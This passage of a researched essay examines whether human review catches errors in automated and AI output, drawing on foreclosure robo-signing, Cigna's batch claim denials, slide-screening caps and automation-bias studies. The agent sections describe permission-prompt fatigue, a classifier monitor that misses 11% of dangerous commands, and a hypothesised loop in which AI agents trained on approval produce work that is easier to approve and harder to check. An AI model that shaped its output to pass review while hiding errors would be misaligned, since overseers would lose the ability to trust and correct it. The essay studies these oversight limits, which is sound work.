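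The logic of this reply is sound, because the rushed signing at Wells Fargo does not show what a trained reviewer would catch with an hour per file. The Independent Foreclosure Review showed that people can find mistakes in a complicated file, but at a cost few organisations would routinely pay.

There is no evidence yet about the arrangements in between. Kasneci and Kasneci offer a perspective and recommendations but do not test them. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models. They found that the literature often invokes human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what power to overrule, and that it argues for most safeguards without measuring them. Supporters therefore cannot show that good review works, and sceptics cannot show that it must fail. But an organisation that presents review as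 a safeguard is best placed to test it, so Green's demand for evidence before use still stands.

### What the sceptics would put in its place

Green's public approval process would catch a system that is unsuitable from the start and stop agencies from listing untested review as a protection, but it would not catch errors in particular cases. It also depends on officials and citizens understanding technical evidence that comes from the agency seeking approval. A trial with ten cases a day is weak evidence of how review will work if a budget cut raises the load to fifty, so the process could miss that problem unless the agency has to return for approval.

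Elish suggests rethinking how regulators certify automated systems. They certify an aircraft's autopilot as software, although it works with a pilot who may have to take over in an emergency. Certifying the two together would test the handover as well as the machine. For document review, that would mean testing the drafting tool and its reviewers together, under realistic deadlines. The certificate would still describe average performance under test conditions, and staff and workloads change.

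Relins and Birks argue that police forces should prefer narrow tools wherever one can do the job, because the builders of a narrow tool have to define a correct answer and can measure how often the tool reaches it. The foreclosure record shows the limit of that advice, because GMAC's template affidavits were about as easy to check as legal documents get, yet most of their text went to court unread.

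Where no narrow tool is suitable, Relins and Birks want forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for specific police tasks. A pause would return the work to officers, who also leave things out of summaries. It may also be hard to enforce, since Relins and Birks note that staff have been adopting these tools on their own initiative as much as through official programmes.

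An independent regulator would decide when the evidence is good enough to end the pause. It would publish its methods, re-evaluate models when they change, and have the power to suspend a system already in use. Proponents say no country has such a body yet. Even a very good regulator would judge systems rather than individual outputs. It might establish that a tool leaves out an important fact in 2% of its summaries, but it could not tell a detective whether the summary on her desk is one of them.

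## How many outputs one person can review

Defenders and critics of human review agree that reviewers need enough time but seldom specify how much. The mortgage settlement required "reasonable time", and Colorado's rules on automated decisions use similar words. Whether a workload leaves enough time can be partly calculated.

### The load ratio

The load ratio is the time needed to check all outputs properly, divided by the time the reviewers have:

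load ratio = (outputs × minutes per proper check) ÷ (reviewers × minutes available to each)

If the ratio is above one, the reviewers cannot check everything properly, however hard they try.

At GMAC, about 400 documents a day reached Jeffrey Stephan's team, and only he could sign them. In an eight-hour day, he had 72 seconds for each document if he did nothing else. Stephan said that comparing an affidavit's figures with the database took up to ten minutes. If a proper check takes that long, 400 documents need 4,000 minutes, and one signer has 480 minutes a day. The load ratio is then about 8.3, so GMAC would have needed nine full-time signers.

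The ratio depends on the assumption that each document takes ten minutes to check. At five minutes, it is 4.2. Some of the 400 documents were deeds and assignments, and if those made up half the total and took one minute each, with the rest still taking ten, the ratio is 4.6. But Stephan's estimate did not cover reading every paragraph or opening the exhibits, so a check that justified his oath would have taken longer. The ratio falls to one only if the average document needed no more than 72 seconds.

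Based on their monthly total, Beth Ann Cottrell and the other seven managers at Chase each handled about 107 documents per working day, a ratio of 2.2 at ten minutes per document. That is well below Stephan's ratio, but Cottrell's checks were no more thorough, so a low ratio makes proper review possible but doesn't ensure that it happens.

The calculation should count only the time set aside for review. The Chase managers also had other duties, so their true ratio was higher. A Wells Fargo signer who completed 100 affidavits in the suggested 30 minutes a day had a ratio of 33.

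A ratio just under one is also too high, because work does not arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and checks of varying length, the average wait before a check begins is the average check length multiplied by r/(1 − r), where r is the ratio. With ten-minute checks, the wait is 40 minutes at a ratio of 0.8 and more than three hours at 0.95. A reviewer with deadlines will feel pressure to hurry well before the ratio reaches one.

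### Where the excess goes

At ten minutes each, Stephan could have checked 48 documents a day, leaving 352. GMAC could have dealt with those in several ways:

| Response | Effect at GMAC | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Let a backlog grow | 1,760 documents waiting after a five-day week | A queue and late filings |
| Hire more signers | Nine people instead of one | Higher payroll |
| Check a sample | 48 checked, 352 sent out unchecked | Documents marked as unreviewed |
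| Spend less time on each | 72 seconds per document | None in the approval record |

When the Wells Fargo manager tried to verify documents, a backlog built up, and CitiMortgage turned to full-time signers. Sampling can show whether a process works, but it gives little protection to any one borrower. If four of each day's 400 documents were wrong, a random sample of 48 would include one of them about every other day. GMAC also could not have sampled honestly as long as every affidavit stated that the signer had personal knowledge.

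If the workload rises and nobody hires staff or allows a queue to form, reviewers end up spending less time on each document, without any manager deciding that they should. This adds no expense or delay, and the record of approvals looks the same as it would after proper review.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this for cheap tests and procedures. Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on the company's list of accepted conditions for the procedure. If it is not, the system sends the claim to a company doctor to sign the denial. Former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches without opening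 patients' files. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Spending one minute on each would have taken her about 2,000 hours. Two months of full-time work contain about 330 hours, so her load ratio would have been about six.

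Before PxDx, a nurse screened such claims and a doctor reviewed them. Processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay the claim. The cost of real review protected patients with small claims, and PxDx removed that protection. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that the change would lead it to reject more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per claim, which would not pay for much of a doctor's time.

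Alan Muney, the former executive who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and mean hiring many more doctors. A Cigna document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. Cigna rejected his first appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

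Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine claims with the right codes, and that nobody loses care, because the review happens after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed jointly with the patients suing it, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial.

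This defence is partly reasonable, because properly checking whether a diagnosis appears on a list takes seconds, and a computer will do it better than a doctor. But Cigna's denial letter told van Terheyden that his test was not medically necessary. That is a judgement about a patient, and nobody can make it from two codes if the reason for the test is in the file. Cigna's load ratio could be low or very high, depending on whether the doctor is signing for the list check or for the judgement of medical necessity.

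### The lawsuit and the new state laws

In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California. Their health plans said that a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, would decide what was medically necessary. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their main claim for benefits but let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to members and violated California's unfair competition law. Cigna had argued that it met the plans' requirement because its doctors controlled the system, but Drozd rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

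At that stage a judge asks only whether the patients would have a case if their allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't settle how Cigna's doctors worked. The case has moved slowly since. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, both sides proposed October 29, 2026 as the date for the patients to ask to represent everyone affected. The trial date was November 30, 2027. By the time of the filing, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a similar case was under way in Connecticut.

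State legislatures have moved faster. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed doctor or other competent health professional to make the final decision on medical necessity, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). That rule alone might not stop batch denials, which already carried a doctor's signature. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 1, 2026, is stricter. It requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives.

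States passed more laws in 2026. The trade publication Becker's (2026), in *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*, describes an Alabama law that forbids insurers to leave coverage decisions solely to AI and calls for decisions to reflect the patient's own circumstances. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* adds that Washington requires annual reports on denials made with AI, and that Maryland requires quarterly reports of adverse decisions and lets its insurance commissioner investigate significant increases.

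These provisions set no minimum time for a review and no maximum number of denials per doctor. Arizona's rule comes close to excluding a 1.2-second review, but an inspector would still have to prove that a particular doctor had not used independent judgement. Maryland's reports could be more useful here, because the load ratio would be easy to work out if the commissioner also asked how many doctors had signed the denials and how many hours they had spent doing so.

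### Code and agents' requests

With AI, drafting a report is much faster than checking it. Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* reports on an industry panel in New Zealand, whose members said that an employee with a generative tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting. Writers used to do about 80% of the total work and reviewers 20%, and those shares have roughly reversed. These figures are the panellists' impressions, not measurements. Someone who produces a report every 20 minutes makes 24 in an eight-hour day. If each takes two hours to review, six reviewers would need a full day to check them all.

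Software teams face the same problem with pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague usually reviews before they are added to the shared code. In April 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that well over 30% of the company's new code involved AI suggestions that its engineers had accepted. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests and that their review times were 91% longer. Some of that extra time may have been spent waiting for a reviewer, in which case the excess pull requests were at least visible as a backlog.

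Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a smaller figure. Among business customers who adopted a more autonomous mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, users of that mode produced about 25% more pull requests. Teams that choose such a mode may differ from others, but a 25% increase would raise a load ratio from a comfortable 0.8 to 1 if the reviewers' hours stayed the same.

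Agents also ask for approval while they work. By default, Claude Code used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file, and a developer could get dozens or hundreds of these requests a day. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of them. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the figure does not prove that users had stopped reading. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that people review an occasional question about the whole task more carefully than frequent small ones.

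To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. They might have been more careful with their own projects, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that its automated alternative was better. Still, the decline within sessions suggests that the catch rate depends on the number of requests as well as the time available for each.

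A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands. Skipping these checks is risky, but it doesn't leave a record of approvals that nobody considered.

Anthropic's solution, called auto mode, has a classifier check most requests instead of a person. The classifier is a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, and it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so also requiring a person to approve every action would have added very little in this study and still let 110 through. For high-stakes changes to systems in live use, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

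Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the number of requests is only part of the problem. An agent's user is trying to finish a task while also judging whether each step is correct and safe. Judging well means following the agent's plans, tool calls and reasoning, which the agent generates faster than anyone can read. Over time, people who delegate the work also lose the skills and the awareness of the task that they need to oversee it. If this is right, the load ratio understates the problem, because an hour of review is less effective late in a shift, or after a year of delegation, than at the start.

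Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train later versions on it. Tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training could produce agents whose work is easier to approve and harder to check. Their position paper reports no new experiment, so the loop remains a hypothesis. They also argue that the way people adapted to search engines may not carry over to agents, because a search engine returns a page to evaluate, whereas an agent asks permission to act, often partway through a long plan.

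Several remedies reduce the load on reviewers directly. Developers can define which actions need approval, have software check whatever does not require judgement, and group related actions so that a person reviews a finished piece of work at once. Employers can require breaks, rotate staff between tasks and divide long sessions into shifts. Breaks and rotation leave each reviewer less time per output, but the quality of review should improve.

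### When volume outgrows any staff

GMAC could have hired eight more signers, but Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that some institutions cannot solve the problem by hiring. Naito starts from the condition V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs and C is the reviewer time available. This means the load ratio, V × L divided by C, must not exceed one.

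If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year while the institution adds a fixed number of reviewers, the load will eventually exceed review capacity, however much spare capacity the institution has at the start. With load growing at 30% a year and no other hiring, doubling the staff postpones the overload by only 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years. Lowering the growth rate does more, and halving a moderate rate roughly doubles the time left before the overload.

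The mathematics is simple, and whether it matters depends on the conditions. Naito limits the argument to fields where all of these hold:

- errors can cause severe or irreversible harm;
- no mechanical check can establish whether an output is correct;
- a human reviewer or the organisation using the output answers for errors;
- anyone can submit, so nothing ties the volume to what reviewers can handle.

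Patent offices, courts and scientific journals fit this description. A hospital whose own staff use AI for diagnosis does not, because it controls its caseload. Mortgage servicers do not fit well either, because they chose how fast to file, even though they did not choose how many borrowers defaulted. Cigna decided which procedures to put on its list. Neither the servicers nor Cigna can use Naito's argument as an excuse, since more staff or a slower pace would have lowered their ratios.

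Some evidence suggests that output is growing. Naito cites research in which authors who started using language models increased their output by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on their field and background. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, which the trade press linked to AI drafting. But these increases may be one-time jumps from adopting a tool rather than growth that continues every year, and nobody has measured whether each output now takes longer to review. If the growth levels off, one large enough round of hiring would solve the problem.

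More accurate AI may not solve the problem if volume also grows. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves its error rate, so the agency approves one and a half times as many harmful applications as before. Naito also argues that AI checkers do not help, because somebody has to verify the checker, but this is too strong. An organisation can test a checker on planted errors without repeating all of its work, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, though it will learn only about the kinds of error it thought to plant.

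Naito proposes limiting what reaches the reviewers without judging its content. An institution would estimate the review burden of each submission from countable features such as pages and patent claims, and cap the total hours its reviewers spend, for example at 100 a week. Submissions over the limits would require extra time or effort that nobody could avoid by automation. Naito gives the example of requiring a verified person to wait at an office for hours for each such submission, but does not recommend it because it would be hard on people who are disabled, poor or far away.

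The cap protects reviewers' time by definition, but it does not stop the queue from growing. It helps by making the overload visible as a backlog, which managers and courts can argue about, instead of letting faster approvals hide it. In a simulation, the full design delayed the overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. Most simulated cases lost that advantage if submitters learned to get around the scoring within about six years. Naito assumed the inputs, so these figures illustrate the argument and do not predict results for any institution.

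### A legal limit on slides

American medical laboratories work under a cap on how much one person may review in a day. A cytotechnologist screens for cervical cancer by examining a smear of cervical cells under a microscope, looking for a few abnormal cells among many thousands. Most slides are normal, so someone who skims them will usually be right, and a missed cancer may not be discovered for years.

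In 1987 Walt Bogdanich of The Wall Street Journal reported that laboratories were missing cancers because overworked screeners, often paid by the slide, rushed through slides. His series on medical laboratories won a Pulitzer Prize the next year. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988, and the law's regulations took effect in 1992.

Under the federal rules, nobody may screen more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and those 100 must take at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes each. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine at most 50. The limit applies to a person's total across all laboratories, so a screener who reaches it at one cannot continue at another. Laboratories must record both the slides and the hours, so an inspector can calculate the workload.

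Under the rules, 100 is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a target. A technical supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener, based on how well that person did on slides that others rechecked, and reassess it at least every six months. A slow or inexperienced screener may therefore have a limit far below 100. GMAC had no comparable limit, and Stephan's workload depended on how many documents arrived.

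Machines complicated the count. Imaging systems now scan a slide and direct the screener to the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. If those areas look normal, the screener may not need to examine the rest. In 2010 the Food and Drug Administration explained how to count such work:

| Review | Counts as |
|---|---|
| Selected areas only | 0.5 slide |
| Whole slide | 1 slide |
| Selected areas, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides |

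A screener who never had to look at a whole slide could thus examine 200 a day. If 20% of slides need a full examination after the selected areas, the average slide counts as 0.7 and the limit is about 142. The weights raise the limit to reflect the time the machine saves, but lower it when the selected areas are not enough and the screener has to do extra work. An employer could count AI-drafted documents in a similar way, giving less weight to a form with three figures to compare than to a summary that someone must check against ten hours of recordings.

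Studies of screeners support having a limit but suggest this one is too high. Elsheikh and colleagues (2010) found that accuracy fell significantly when cytotechnologists using one imaging system screened more than 100 slides a day, and Levi and colleagues (2012) found a similar decline with another system. An American Society of Cytopathology task force later recommended that screeners using these systems average no more than 70 slides a day and screen for no more than seven hours a day.

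It is harder to tell how many cancers have been caught because of the cap. The same reforms introduced proficiency tests and rescreening of some normal slides, and laboratories later changed how they prepared slides and began testing for the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Any improvement since 1992 could have several causes. The workload studies are better evidence on the narrower question of whether people miss more when they screen more, but they compare higher and lower workloads within laboratories that were already subject to the cap.

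## Whether reviewers catch a machine's errors when they have time

Reviewers can miss a machine's mistakes even when they have plenty of time. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, more than 12 minutes each, and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half saw ChatGPT's normal suggestions, and the other half saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

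*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The second group's average includes the three cases without planted errors. If that group did as well as the first on those cases, it lost about 28 points on each flawed case. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among physicians who read a wrong suggestion may have been larger. The course may have reduced the loss, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

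### Deferring to the machine

The usual explanation is automation bias, which the EU AI Act expects overseers to guard against. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

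*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports how accurately radiologists rated mammograms when given correct or wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly with correct suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Because these figures compare wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with none, part of the drop may come from losing good advice.

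In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. Some of the markings were false and flagged something harmless. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable on their own but only 23.3% after seeing the false marking. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from 30 readings, so false markings may influence experts more than these results suggest.

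*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on identification tasks. When an AI system gave wrong advice on an easy task, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. A background in AI made no measurable difference. Together with the mammogram and brain-scan results, this suggests that knowing the task helps reviewers avoid a machine's errors more than knowing about AI does.

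### When errors are rare

A reviewer who distrusts machines can still miss an error because errors are rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues tested volunteers on an artificial baggage-screening task. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that the volunteers found about 93% of the targets when half the trials contained one, but about 70% when only 1% did.

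The effect also occurs among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested mammographers on the same cancers in two settings. The mammographers missed 12% of the cancers in an experiment where half the cases had cancer. They missed 30% in their ordinary clinical work, where about 1% of cases had cancer, according to the summary *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*.

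People may also catch common errors but miss rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a foreclosure reviewer who regularly finds wrong late fees could overlook the one borrower in thousands who was never in default.

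One explanation of the low-prevalence effect is that when problems are rare, people need stronger signs of a problem before they report one. This is reasonable, because a doubtful feature is probably innocent if nearly every case is fine. The higher threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more misses. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyse the research in these terms in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

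Others blame habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who keep answering "nothing here" may start to give that answer too quickly. But when Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, forcing people to respond more slowly did not raise detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms.

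Extra time may have done so little because reviewers' minds wander, and more time doesn't help much when someone isn't paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

These experiments used images, and reading a document is a different task. The closest evidence on how people review AI output is Anthropic's coding study, in which most testers approved the one dangerous command among many harmless requests.

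### Text that gives no warning

Careless human work often has visible signs, such as misspelled names or unfinished paragraphs. A language model writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones, so the reviewer loses a cue about where to look. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make AI advice seem more credible, especially as people under mental strain already tend to skip checks. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

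Omissions, like the alibi missing from the detective's summary, leave even less in the text to alert a reviewer. The review *For the record*, which covers software that drafts clinical notes, reports that clinicians may find omissions particularly hard to spot.

Clinicians who do spot the flaws may spend a long time fixing them. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), researchers analysed 146,000 online conversations between patients and doctors, then compared AI drafts with real replies. They concluded that physicians could take longer to edit a draft than to write the reply themselves.

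### Why a better model can make the reviewer worse

As a model improves, its errors become rarer, and the prevalence effect implies that reviewers will miss a larger share of them. Suppose reviewers behave like Wolfe's volunteers and errors fall from 50% of outputs to 1%. In 1,000 outputs, reviewers would at first miss 7% of 500 errors, or 35. After the improvement, they would miss 30% of ten errors, or three. Far fewer errors would get through, although each would be about four times as likely to be missed.

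The total number of missed errors rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls, and in that experiment it came nowhere near doing so. But an organisation can undo the benefit by using the better model for far more work or for more dangerous decisions. It can also overestimate its reviewers by relying on a catch rate measured when errors were common. Many experiments can lead to this mistake because their planted errors are much more frequent than a good model's errors. In the trial in Pakistan, half the cases contained planted errors.

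Reviewers also have less to gain from checking, as the calculation for the foreclosure affidavits showed. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking every line of a financial brief takes 27 minutes and missing an error loses ten hours, so a full check saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 4.5%. Below that, a reviewer who skims is using their time reasonably, even though signing implies a full check. In the paper's tests, AI reviewers checked more as the stated error rate rose but did not follow the calculation closely. People may respond differently.

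In a survey of 380 law students reported in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), those who had repeatedly come across invented case citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, while those who had never seen one rated theirs at 2.8. Bad experiences may make people more careful, in which case people may check a better model less because they see fewer errors. The cause could also run the other way, since students who check more citations will find more fakes.

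Training on human approval may also make the remaining errors harder to spot, a concern that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which discusses AI that does research, shares with Mitchell and colleagues. Reviewers would then catch a smaller share of errors even if they stayed just as alert. This has been argued rather than measured, but *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI medical advice, also warns that high accuracy can make people accept the remaining errors.

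Reviewers do not always accept a machine's rare errors. In a pathology trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Only 12 of those 120 readings, or one in ten, met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they may have misread some of those cases without the AI as well. Still, these results are far better than those from the mammogram experiment.

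### Judging before seeing the answer

An obvious remedy for people deferring to a machine's answer is to have them write down their own first. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this in *EduPanel*. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, with a warning to verify and not copy. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, which gave 26 usable planted errors.

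Although the experts had been warned and had already recorded their own scores, they objected to only 44% of the planted errors. They also objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of the largest errors, which were four points off.

But the experts seldom adopted the AI's errors. When the AI's score was a planted error, they revised their own score 21% of the time, and only 17% of those revisions went towards the false score. Writing their own score first seems to have done more to protect that score than to help them recognise the AI's mistake. The study had no group that saw the AI's score first, so it cannot show how much of this protection came from scoring first.

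A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues varied whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the doctor. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors diagnosed better in both cases than with conventional resources. Doctors can therefore benefit from AI advice even when they don't judge the case first.

This method takes a lot of the reviewer's time, though, because they do the whole job and then compare answers. The load ratio is therefore at least as high as it would be without the machine. That may be acceptable for reading a scan, which takes an expert a few minutes. It makes little sense for a 50-page report, because the reviewer would have to write their own version first.

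### Showing sources, reasoning or a warning

Citing sources should make an AI system's answer faster to check, but it also makes a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

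In 48 cases, a physician's original answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when no source seemed to support the AI's, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when at least one did. These numbers are small, and convincing sources were not assigned at random, so the questions with such sources may simply have been harder.

Trusting a well-sourced answer was generally sensible. The AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source, and on 65.8% of the others. But this trust was misplaced when a source appeared to support a wrong answer. A reviewer who confirms only that a citation exists and mentions the right disease may become more confident without having checked the claim.

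Showing more of the AI's work had a similar effect. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, one that used tools physicians could verify and one that only reasoned. Over-reliance, meaning trust in an incorrect output, was 27.4% without tools and 23.9% with them, while distrust of correct outputs was 52.9% without tools and 4.6% with them. Visible evidence mainly helped physicians accept good answers. In a separate experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations.

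General warnings about a system's reliability have a poor record of helping reviewers catch its errors. In chest X-ray research described in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed incorrect advice even after learning the system was unreliable. A warning that covers every output doesn't show reviewers which ones are wrong. A confidence score for each output would be more useful, provided the scores are lower for wrong outputs.

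### Giving reasons and adding a reader

An organisation could also require reviewers to explain why they agree. In a 2021 experiment that Dong and colleagues cite, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that making people think before accepting advice can reduce over-reliance. The newer trials did not test written reasons, but in one the teaching experts had to rate their agreement with each AI score, and in another the physicians had to rate each source. Both groups still let many errors through, which suggests that an extra question is not enough if people answer it from the same impression that misled them.

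Reasons may work better if reviewers have to cite something specific, such as the date of the last payment and the page where it appears. That takes longer, but somebody else can check it. A free-text box will probably fill up with phrases like "reviewed and agreed", much as the foreclosure affidavits all had the same sentence about personal knowledge.

Adding a second reviewer is a more predictable way to catch more errors. Suppose two people each catch 44% of errors and raise false alarms on 10% of correct outputs, as the teaching experts did. If their mistakes are independent and either can stop an output, together they catch 1 − 0.56², or 69%, of errors. Their false alarms rise to 19%, and the review takes twice as many hours.

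A majority vote would do worse, because the chance that at least two of three such readers notice an error is only 41%, lower than for one reader alone. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this pattern among people labelling data. Adding judgements reduced misses in almost every condition, but not in one where targets were rare and individuals already missed more than half of them. For rare errors, a single objection should be enough to send an output back.

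Readers also tend to make the same mistakes, so the 69% is optimistic. One of the teaching videos gave the wrong stage of the cell cycle for DNA copying. The AI detected the error, but all 12 experts accepted it when they watched the video alone, so adding a second expert would not have helped. Having two people search together was also one of the remedies for missed rare targets that failed in experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. Independent readings are more promising, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known targets among the images was no better than double screening.

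The second reader could be another machine. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, and the number was growing each year despite penalties for lawyers. They planted citation errors in excerpts from legal briefs, and OpenAI's GPT-5 found 84.4% of them. Its score on a combined measure of misses and false alarms implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false. A lawyer can dismiss a false warning by looking up the case, so the model may still be worth using, but a lawyer who dismisses many may start to ignore the warnings.

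*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI's comments had drawn their attention to the issues the AI had flagged.

### A case where person and machine did better together

The strongest evidence that review can work comes from a setting similar to the foreclosure courts. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment. Staff attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles spend an average of about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen requirements in files of about 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court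 had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment entirely.

They then recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes per case. Some worked alone, while others had an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the passages in the file that supported it. The table shows how often each arrangement produced the right answer.

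| Requirement | Student alone | AI alone | Student with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence of agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
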